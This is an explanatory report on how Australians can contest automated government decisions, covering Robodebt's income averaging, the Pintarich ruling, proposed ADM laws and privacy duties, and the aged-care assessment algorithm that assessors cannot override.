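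It is hard to say how many companies follow the voluntary advice. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had implemented responsible practices. These figures cover responsible AI in general, so the share of companies with a working process for challenges could be higher or lower than 29%, particularly as many firms already handle complaints for other reasons.

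### What scientists and engineers made of the principle

For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO about Australia's eight AI ethics principles between February and April 2021. Each participant received a summary of the principles beforehand and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. The interviewers asked how each of these had come up, what the participant had done about it and what tools would help. The median interview lasted 37 minutes. The researchers then sorted the answers by principle.

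| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

The low count for contestability may reflect the participants' projects rather than how important they thought the principle was. They chose principles relevant to their own work, and some worked on invasive species or drones, where nobody has an application refused. They also all worked for CSIRO and had either volunteered or been suggested by colleagues, so the count is better evidence of how seldom the issue arose there than of what Australian developers in general believe.

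As an example of contestability, one of the eight participants described a medical system that flagged high-risk patients but also let clinicians send unflagged patients for further review. This safeguard is useful, but it lets only clinicians disagree with the system. A patient whom both the system and the clinician overlooked would have no way to object.

Other participants conflated contestability with explanation. One pointed out that autonomous systems log and time-stamp the data they collect, so a team accused of collecting data somewhere without permission could show what had happened. Another doubted that clients could "critically evaluate or contest" a complicated output.

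One participant raised a problem that neither an override nor a log would solve. If a result depends on assumptions the team made early in a project, the team may not be able to rerun everything with different ones. Someone can perhaps get a single result corrected, but if they object to how the team built the system, there may be no money or data to redo the work.

Sanderson and colleagues recommend letting users override a system's recommendations and giving them an explicit option to disagree. Where possible, people should be able to opt in or out. Developers should also explain how to contest an output, possibly alongside the output, and consider vulnerable groups throughout. Of these suggestions, the explanation would help Nadia most, because it is meant for the people affected as well as the professionals who use the system.

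They also argue that the Australian principles are written more for users and affected people than for developers, and propose adding "design notes" with practical suggestions. The notes would keep transparency and contestability as separate tasks. The interviews support this advice, since a developer who treats the two as one could build a thorough log without giving people anywhere to send an objection.

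## Robodebt and the proposed laws on automated government decisions

Robodebt was a federal scheme that compared tax records with welfare records and used averaged income to claim money back from people who had received benefits. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran it in several forms from 2015 until late 2019. People could ask for an internal review and then go to a federal tribunal. Some won, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes for more than two years after a tribunal member first explained why the practice had no legal basis.

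### How averaging created debts

By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year. If that total was higher than the income someone had reported while on benefits, the software sent the person a request to explain the difference. If no better information arrived, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

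Suppose Daniel, a warehouse worker, earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. He then loses his job, and for the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing and receives $600 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 a fortnight. His employer tells the tax office only that he earned $26,000 that financial year.

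| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Income Daniel earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit he would get on the averaged income | not relevant | $150 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to $5,850, and a 10% recovery fee could add another $585. Daniel owes nothing.

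Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it is a poor method for people on benefits, many of whom claim because they have lost a job or work irregular shifts. The mistake it produces also differs from the duplicated payroll entry that caused Nadia to lose her benefit, because Daniel's tax record is accurate. An officer who checked the data and repeated the calculation would get $5,850 again, and would have to question the method to find the mistake.

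### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records usually started an investigation, and officers could ask employers for payroll records. The automated version left most of that work to the recipient. Daniel would have had to find payslips or bank statements, possibly from several years earlier, and enter the figures online, even if his employer had closed. If he had moved house and never seen the letter, the software would have averaged his income because he had not replied.

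The letters did not clearly explain averaging, so recipients could easily assume that Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, had found income they had forgotten. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that early letters also left out the phone number of the department's dedicated helpline.

The department was legally required to prove that a debt existed. In March 2017, Terry Carney set aside a Robodebt debt on this ground. Carney was a law professor and long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed welfare decisions. He reasoned that a missing payslip did not prove an overpayment, and that the department had legal powers to get the records itself. If Daniel could not find his payslips, the department had still not shown that he owed anything.

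### Why winning did not stop the scheme

A recipient who found the right documents could often get a debt reduced or cancelled. The department recalculated the debt using that person's correct fortnightly figures. It learned nothing about the people who had not replied, and it kept averaging their incomes.

A tribunal win was a greater threat to the scheme because the tribunal could reject the method itself. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, and those decisions did not bind members hearing other cases. The department could have appealed against Carney's decisions to the tribunal's second level, which published its reasons, but it let them stand. Successful applicants therefore no longer owed the debt, and advisers to later applicants had no published ruling to cite.

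Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt to zero, which left the judge with little to decide. A second Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, then sued. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. About a week later it conceded that averaging alone could not support Amato's debt, and the court made orders to that effect.

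A legal challenge finally ended the scheme, which can be seen as a success for contestability. But it took a legal aid service willing to run a test case, and then a second one when the government removed the first client's reason to sue. Daniel could not have done that over $5,850. If the government had cancelled his debt, the sensible course for him would have been to accept that and drop the case.

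Complaints to the ombudsman did not expose the problem either. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, said the Royal Commission later found that some officials had acted to mislead the ombudsman and obstruct the investigation into the scheme (iTnews, *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*). The bill he was promoting in response imposed a duty on public servants to assist the ombudsman's investigators.

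### The scale of the harm

Justice Bernard Murphy, approving a class-action settlement in the Federal Court in June 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Under the settlement, the government refunded what it had collected, gave up the remaining debts and paid $112 million in compensation. The compensation would have been less than $300 each if shared equally among the people who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a later claim, which relied on evidence that the Royal Commission had uncovered.

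The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging in this way would probably need a change in the law, but the cabinet proposal left this out. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The commission also heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

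Since 2001, social security law had let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions (Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, 2024). That provision allowed a computer to do only what an officer could lawfully do. An officer could not lawfully have raised Daniel's debt by dividing $26,000 by 26, so neither could a computer.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

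Two of the commission's recommendations concern ADM in general. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asks the government to consider legislating a consistent framework for automation in its services. Under the same recommendation, wherever an agency uses ADM, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Business rules are the instructions a system follows, such as "divide annual income by 26".

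In Recommendation 17.2, the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover each system's technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

The clear path to review would probably have made the least difference to Robodebt, because a path to review already existed. Publishing the business rules might have helped far more. Any welfare lawyer who read the instruction to divide by 26 would have known that the income test applied to each fortnight separately, and could have objected before the first letter went out. An auditor with access to unpublished tribunal decisions could have seen that the department was repeatedly losing on the same point. The commission also recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and that the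 tribunal publish the important ones.

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government, in its formal response, accepted or agreed in principle to all 56 recommendations. Because both recommendations on automated decision-making begin with "consider", accepting them did not commit the government to passing a law. The independent MP Kate Chaney complains that the government accepted both but has not implemented them. Read literally, most of recommendation 17.2 only requires the government to consider what it proposes, but the three conditions in 17.1 on review, websites and algorithms are not worded as things to consider.

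### When a computer's letter is not a decision

Many rights of review in Australia require a "decision", and the Federal Court's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) suggests that a computer-generated letter may not contain one.

Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter stating that he could settle the debt, including interest, by paying a lump sum of about $839,000 by a certain date. After he paid, the tax office told him that he still owed more interest, because the officer had never decided to waive it and the letter was a mistake.

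Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily involves someone reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had gone through the mental process of waiving the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the way governments work, and that people should be able to rely on a letter that any reasonable reader would take for a decision. The majority's test is also awkward to apply to automation, because the more completely an agency automates a task, the less likely a court is to find a mental process by any official.

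The judgment has limits because it concerned one officer's misuse of a template, and the taxpayer wanted to hold the agency to the letter rather than have the letter overturned. Some laws also avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the decision of a named official. Social security law does this, so Daniel could have sought review of his debt. The risk is greater where no such provision exists, because a person might have to argue in court about whether anyone had made a decision before arguing about whether the result was right.

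A narrow definition of "decision" also leaves out the earlier steps in a process. The Attorney-General's Department describes a decision in this field as something final or operative that determines the matter. If software gives Nadia a fraud score and an officer later refuses her claim, the refusal is a decision, but the score probably is not. She can challenge the refusal, but the score may keep influencing how the agency treats her. The department's paper also uses the wider term "administrative action", as does the federal AI impact assessment tool. A law using that term would cover more of what computers do.

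### The government's consultation and its results

The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on a new framework for automated decision-making (ADM) in November 2024. It had searched federal legislation and found 46 Acts that authorise ADM. Some only grant the authority, while others add safeguards. The department cited a 2024 law on a register of text message sender names as an example of fuller safeguards. A person's protection may therefore depend on which Act the agency is using and when Parliament last amended it.

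The paper also explains why the government wants to keep automating decisions. It relies partly on a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, which found that complicated and frequently amended legislation, high staff turnover and pressure of work lead officials to make mistakes. A well-designed system can apply such rules faster and more consistently. The paper accepts that automated systems can also build a misreading of the law into code, or apply fixed criteria where an official should have considered the individual case. It says automation should not displace people's review rights.

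Robodebt complicates the argument from consistency. The system treated similar cases alike, in that it averaged everybody's income in the same way. When one officer misreads the law, some claimants avoid the error because a different officer handles their case, but a misreading built into an automated system is applied to every case.

The consultation closed in January 2025. It drew 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and officials held eight roundtables and three smaller discussions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Participants wanted notices to state how far an agency had relied on automated decision-making, and agencies to tell people about internal and external review. They also wanted human intervention to be possible at several stages, including to replace an incorrect decision. They accepted exemptions in exceptional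 circumstances, such as national security.

At least 15 of the 20 survey respondents rated each of seven measures as very important, including a notice that came with the decision, a human who could fix errors and a right to ask for review. None thought the rules for ADM should be less strict than those for human decisions. The respondents were volunteers and too few to represent the public, and six had not known that agencies used ADM. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) responds to several of the harder questions about design, including whether agencies should have to notify people at a fixed point in the process or be free to choose, and whether safeguards should vary with risk.

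### Drafting guidance and a promised framework

While the framework is being developed, the old provisions stay in force and Parliament keeps passing new ones, so the drafting office's guidance has some influence on how much protection each new law contains. In November 2025 that office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), said it was good practice for the law to expressly require that each person be told that an automated system had made the decision. It also told agencies to consider leaving some functions entirely to people, such as reviewing other decisions.

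The March 2026 version no longer includes that wording on notice. It says ADM provisions should include transparency requirements and safeguards, and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones. The department may well ask for the same duty or a stricter one. But outsiders can no longer learn from the guidance what a new law should contain, so they cannot easily tell when a bill falls short.

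The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says an agency should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a law that lets a computer exercise discretion or make an evaluative judgment, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. The agency should also work out whether merits review is available when an official replaces the computer's decision with a new one. Otherwise, a person could persuade an official to replace a bad decision and then find that they can't appeal the new one.

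In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission recommended considering a framework for ADM, the government promised to develop one for federal agencies. It made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and put the attorney-general in charge of it. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (techpartner.news, 2026) quotes the stated aim as recognising the importance of "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making".

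Some of the criticism has gone a little too far. Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*, wrote in September that the government had still not committed to introducing transparency or safeguards for ADM. The July announcement was a commitment of a sort, though it contained no rules. There is also a reasonable case for taking time over a law that must fit with 46 others.

That case is weaker while the government is extending automation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. The bill proposed to let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner who co-directs the Human Technology Institute, said it would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review.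 *Robodebt encore* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the bill passed in August amid official denials about automation. Parliament has dealt with the power to automate some of the most personal decisions in government before settling the general safeguards.

Agencies have also been slow to disclose their use of ADM. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information, checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to use ADM. iTnews reports that only four disclosed using it, while another nine mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on its use. The plain-language explanations in recommendation 17.1 need no new law, so agencies could have published them at any time since 2023.

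### Kate Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September 2026. She had argued in an earlier policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), that a mandatory framework with light, risk-based duties would help the government to automate more, because people would trust the results.

Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as setting one standard for the whole government, with transparency about where agencies use ADM, human override for high-risk decisions and "a fast, genuine right to review". OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, lists the provisions in more detail. Its summary is machine-written and carries a warning about possible errors, so the details below may not match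 the bill's wording.

Agencies would have to notify people affected by an automated decision and give them a meaningful explanation. The department would need to tell Daniel that it had divided his annual income by 26. A letter saying only that a computer had compared his income with tax records would leave him as puzzled as the people who received the real letters, so the value of the requirement depends largely on what counts as "meaningful".

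An agency would have to make sure that a human could override a high-risk system by replacing its result. This addresses the complaint about an aged-care assessment tool whose results assessors could not change. It would have done less about Robodebt, where officers could and did alter individual debts. An override helps when an official thinks the computer is wrong, and the department's official position was that averaging was right. The requirement also depends on the agency classifying the system as high-risk, which a department that saw its debt letters as routine requests for information might not have done.

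OPAX describes the bill as preserving the existing ways to have a decision reviewed. That would stop an agency from using automation to take an appeal away, but it is weaker than a new right to review and may not help someone who had no appeal to begin with. Chaney's own description of the bill suggests something stronger.

Other provisions, the most relevant to Robodebt, deal with whole systems. The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. It would require a risk assessment before an agency automates an action. It would also set up a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them, which corresponds to recommendation 17.2. If an auditor had asked in 2016 for the legal basis of averaging, the department would have had to produce the 2014 advice or explain why it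 would not. But the ombudsman asked questions in 2017 and received misleading answers, so the value of an audit power depends on the auditor's ability to get the documents.

The independent MP Monique Ryan, a former paediatric neurologist, seconded the bill. She objected to basing care decisions on averages because "there's no such thing as an average patient", as quoted in the Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. According to Wright, Council on the Ageing Australia, which represents older people, also wants people to know when an agency has used an automated system and to have access to someone with the authority to change the result. The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations raised similar concerns about the NDIS.

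Chaney also cites a survey of her constituents, in which more than 80% were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. More than 760 constituents took part in the consultation for her policy paper. People who answer an MP's survey tend to care about its subject already, so the figures probably overstate concern in the wider population.

According to OPAX, as of late November 2026 the bill had not progressed since the day of its introduction. Bills from independents seldom become law without government support, and four of Chaney's five other bills on the same OPAX page have already dropped off the House's list of business. The bill is more likely to be useful as a detailed proposal that people can compare with the government's framework when it appears.

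### The privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026

The duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies, which begins on 10 December 2026, falls on federal agencies as well as on the companies that the Privacy Act covers. It applies when three conditions are met:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one.
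- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must state the kinds of personal information such programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help make. *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the duty covers decisions made after that date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

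techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* reports that the OAIC expects "computer program" to be broad enough to include ordinary office software and chatbots. On that reading, an agency could not avoid the obligation by calling its payroll match simple software, as it might under Australia's AI ethics principles. The terms "substantially and directly related" and "significantly affect" are narrower, and the OAIC asked for views on both in May 2026.

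The duty provides very little for the person affected. Nadia would still not know that a program had decided her own claim, and the duty gives her no right to an explanation, a human reviewer or a new decision. The policies will probably be read mainly by journalists, advocates and regulators, who can use them to find out which organisations automate what.

Two committees of the New South Wales Law Society suggested that the OAIC's guidance should also address how well organisations notify the people affected, according to LSJ, the society's journal. They want organisations to tell people promptly whether a decision can be reviewed, what the time limits are and what to do next. The guidance could encourage this, but people would still get a review only where the law provides one.

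A further round of privacy reform does not appear to fill the gap. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) is an exposure draft, published for public comment before any bill reaches Parliament. Its six schedules cover definitions, the handling of personal information, data security, access and erasure, research, and companies that process data for others, but none is devoted to automated decisions. The summary of measures in the department's accompanying consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, includes neither a right to challenge automated decisions nor the right, which the government had earlier supported, to request meaningful information about them.

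Parts of the draft could still affect people in Nadia's position. The draft would require organisations to collect, use and disclose personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", taking account of the risk of harm to the person. But that test would not apply where an Australian law requires or authorises the use, and an agency with statutory authority for its system would probably rely on this exception.

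The draft would also add an exception to people's existing right to see their own personal information. An organisation could refuse access if, after it had taken reasonable steps to provide it, access remained unreasonable or impracticable because it was technically impossible or infeasible. The organisation would have to give written notice of the refusal and explain in it how to complain. Nadia's $1,280 income figure is easy to retrieve, but a score held in a machine-learning system might not be, and a person who wants to dispute such a score has the greatest need to see it. Public comment on the draft closed on 18 September 2026, according to IAPP's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*.

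## The aged-care algorithm that assessors could not overrule

Since 1 November 2025, a computer program has decided how much government funding many older Australians receive for care at home. An assessor still visits or phones the person and enters their answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). But the assessor is not allowed to change the funding level the program produces, even if it looks wrong. People can ask for a review, so the decisions are formally contestable, but the reviewer may have to follow the same rules as the program.

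### From an assessor's answers to a budget

The IAT originated with a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that the government replace its separate assessment programs with one. The tool now sets funding under Support at Home, which has eight ongoing levels. At launch, these provided between $10,731 and $78,106 a year, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide by the home-care company Mable.

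Suppose Joan is 84, lives alone, and has arthritis and early dementia. Her daughter helps her to shower. The assessor asks what Joan can do for herself and, where needed, runs one or more of 11 clinically validated tests on matters such as memory, mobility or mood. An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described in papers released under freedom of information law:

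1. It identifies Joan's functional abilities, such as whether she can wash and cook.
2. It considers how well her needs are already being met, which is where her daughter's help might count.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of someone with the same abilities and the same help. Her dementia might be one.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls this a rules-based algorithm, meaning that it follows fixed instructions. The third layer, however, consists of regression equations, in which the weight of each factor is estimated from past cases. This means that people wrote only part of the formula, and the rest came from data. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the data included scores from experts who estimated how much support people needed.

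A separate algorithm puts Joan in a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the funding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists the legal powers covered by its automation arrangements, including the powers to set the funding level and priority category, decide the order in which people receive places, and allocate the places. Joan could go from her interview to the start of her care without an official making any of these decisions.

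A wrong priority category can do as much harm as a wrong funding level. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that people in their nineties learned they might have to wait a year, and that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait.

### How assessors lost the override

Early departmental guidance promised assessors an override, but the department withdrew it before the tool went live, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The government made this choice in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate hearing evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, before Parliament had passed the new Aged Care Act and more than a year before the government registered the *Aged Care Rules 2025*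 in September 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

The department later presented the change as a legal necessity. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, written for the eve of the launch, it described section 81-10 of the Rules as "prescriptive", leaving no room for a funding level other than the tool's. That may well be a correct reading, but the government wrote the Rules after it had decided against an override.

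Assessors still have an override button, but they can use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They can't use it to move Joan from level 4 to level 5. The program prompts them for a reason when they press it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor how often assessors used the button and to raise improper use with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but the employers hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, which gives them a reason to discourage staff from using the button.

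Senator David Pocock asked officials what assessors were for if they could not change the result. The department's answer, in the released papers, is that assessors apply their clinical judgment earlier, when they choose tests and record answers. This fairly describes most of an assessor's work, but it does not address cases where an assessor notices something important that the form does not ask about.

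The department said assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either, but should consider culturally appropriate tests. Assessors made very little use of one such test, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, during the first half of the trial that supplied data for the algorithm. The department reminded them partway through the trial to carry out the memory tests.

That trial ran for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department often cites this number as evidence that the algorithm is sound. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data for the department, was much more cautious. It looked at whether the data were good enough to build a classification system, and did not examine the modelling. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25, and it advised running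 such systems for a period before letting them affect anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

Taylor Fry also found that assessors used each of the tests for depression and two kinds of incontinence in under 3% of cases, which is fewer than about 660 people. The firm thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for the tests. That explanation is reasonable, but the trial still contained little information about people with these problems.

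Liao reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. This is consistent with the department's figure of 22,002, because that trial tested questions and gathered answers from which the department could build an algorithm. Testing the finished algorithm would have meant comparing its funding levels with what experienced assessors thought the same people needed.

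### What a reviewer can change

The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) separates the classification assessment (sections 75 to 77), which an assessor carries out, from the classification decision (section 78). According to departmental emails, the decision must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe.

It is less clear who makes the decision. An October 2025 email says that officials called assessment delegates make it, using the algorithm. The department's public statement from December says that decisions on ongoing home support are automated and that delegates make only certain others. The department accepts that people can have these decisions reviewed, so Joan should not have to prove that a decision exists. But she might reasonably want to ask the decision-maker for reasons, and if the December statement is right, there is no such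 person to ask.

Suppose Joan gets level 4, worth about $29,700 a year, and believes she should have level 5, worth about $39,700. She has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing for a review, and her chances of success depend on what went wrong.

If the assessor wrongly recorded that Joan showers without help, the reviewer can correct that answer, and the algorithm may then produce level 5. An ordinary internal review can fix this mistake, as it can Nadia's duplicated payroll entry.

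Even if every answer is accurate, the assessor may think level 4 is too low because Joan becomes badly confused in the evenings and the form has no question about that. A reviewer who agrees with the assessor still has no error to correct. If the Rules assign level 4 to Joan's answers, then level 4 is the lawful result, and the reviewer must reach it just as the program did.

Merits review would not obviously help, because the new decision-maker can choose a different result only where the law permits more than one, and the department reads the law as permitting only one.

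A court might not help either. Liao reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, likened the tool to Robodebt. Both schemes left staff deferring to a computer, but Robodebt's income averaging broke the law, while the department argues that the law requires this algorithm. If a judge found that the department had followed the Rules, they could intervene only on another ground, such as the Rules going further than the Act allows.

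The third layer, the regression equations, may be a weak point in the department's reading. An official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations. If a decision has to follow a method that the Rules prescribe, Joan's lawyer could ask where they prescribe the equations. Other wording in the Rules may supply an answer, but Joan would have a respectable argument.

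Joan also has to know what to dispute. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025), her notice contains a summary of her needs and goals, her level, her quarterly budget and a list of approved services. The department does not list her recorded answers, or any account of how the algorithm used them, among the notice's contents. The summary might reveal the mistake about the shower, but it probably would not show whether the algorithm had given any weight to her dementia.

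When assessors can change only the inputs, they are also tempted to falsify them. An assessor who is sure that Joan needs level 5 could describe her abilities as slightly worse than they are until the program assigns that level. Joan would get the right budget, but the department would be refining its algorithm with false data.

### The 989 requests for review

Liao gives the fullest published count of review requests. People made 989 requests after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. If the count runs to early June 2026, the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 140.

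Several things could explain the rise. The algorithm may produce more wrong results than assessors did. A new program with new budgets may prompt more complaints in its first months, and people may have learned from heavy press coverage that they could complain. Assessors who once would have fixed a doubtful result on the spot can now only suggest that the client ask for a review. The pace seems to have slowed, since Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* put the total at about 800 by late March.

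By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

The department changed 22% of the decisions in its finalised cases. Joan's daughter, wondering whether a review is worth the trouble, might find it more useful to know how often reviewers changed a decision when they either confirmed or changed it. Only 224 requests are known to have ended in one of those two ways, and reviewers changed the decision in 132 of them, or 59%. If the 65 unexplained cases were included, the share would be 46% if reviewers had confirmed every decision and 68% if they had changed every one.

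Both percentages are correct, but the 22% counts people who withdrew as though they had lost. Some may have dropped their requests because the department had already fixed the problem or offered a new assessment. Others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. The published totals do not separate these groups or show why 102 people had no standing.

The government can accurately describe all these numbers as small relative to the number of assessments. In March 2026 the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, insisted that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, they would have completed about 117,000 in the seven months to June. On that estimate, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review, and reviewers had changed about one decision in 900.

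The 59% figure is a poor estimate of the error rate across all decisions, because the people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than average. Someone with dementia and no family nearby may never open the notice, let alone write to Canberra within 28 days.

The legal limits on reviewers distort the figures further. If a reviewer can correct only the inputs, the 132 changed decisions would mostly involve wrong or missing information. The 92 affirmed decisions could include cases like Joan's in the second example, where the answers were accurate but the budget was still too low. A defect in the formula could therefore affect thousands of people and hardly appear in the review statistics.

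Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 cases of what it considered incorrect outcomes. These cases are good reason to investigate, but nobody knows how many cases its members looked at to find them, and providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets.

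A random sample of recent assessments would give a better estimate. Experienced clinicians could reassess the same people without seeing the algorithm's result, and researchers could then measure how often, by how much and in which direction the clinicians' and algorithm's results differed.

### The argument for one standard

The government's best argument is fairness between people seeking care. Under the old arrangements, one assessor might have recommended level 4 for Joan and another level 5. Funding is limited, so a generous assessment for one person can mean a smaller budget or a longer wait for someone else. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says its approach gives people with similar characteristics and functional needs the same funding.

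Rae has also said that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. Healthed accepts that this may be true, but argues that fixing allocation errors doesn't give older people a system they can understand or contest. The meaning of the figure also depends on how the government decided that an allocation was incorrect. If it compared past funding with what the new algorithm would have given, the figure would show only that the two systems disagree.

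Critics sometimes overstate the technical case as well. Open Forum argues that each of the 11 tests has an inherent error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors can also cancel out, as when one test overstates Joan's needs and another understates them. They would do the most damage if several tests missed the same kind of problem. Open Forum's stronger objection is that no studies have measured how well integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Without such studies, the department can show that it treats similar answers alike, but not that it gives people what they need.

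The department could also allow overrides while limiting inconsistency. The program already prompts assessors for a reason whenever they use the button, and the department already planned to monitor its use. It could also publish how often each assessment organisation made overrides and look into those with unusually high rates. Some inconsistency would remain, but the department could measure its effects.

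### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

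The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law did not let assessors replace the tool's decisions, even when they judged an outcome clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman and the department agree about the law but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

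The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how the algorithm turned answers into results, and that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The criticism over 17.1, which covers plain explanations and outside scrutiny, is well founded, but the one over 17.2 seems a little harsh on a health department, since that recommendation concerns an auditor for the whole government.

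The Ombudsman considered the tool a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, in an email of 19 October 2025 about recommendation 17.1, a departmental official had written that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are defensible, because the algorithm is simple enough for a statistician to follow but outsiders did not have the equations. The department knew before the launch that outside scrutiny was technically possible, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

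The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. That is a useful test, because if Joan's advocate could enter her answers and get level 4, the advocate could then change one answer at a time to see which ones affected the level.

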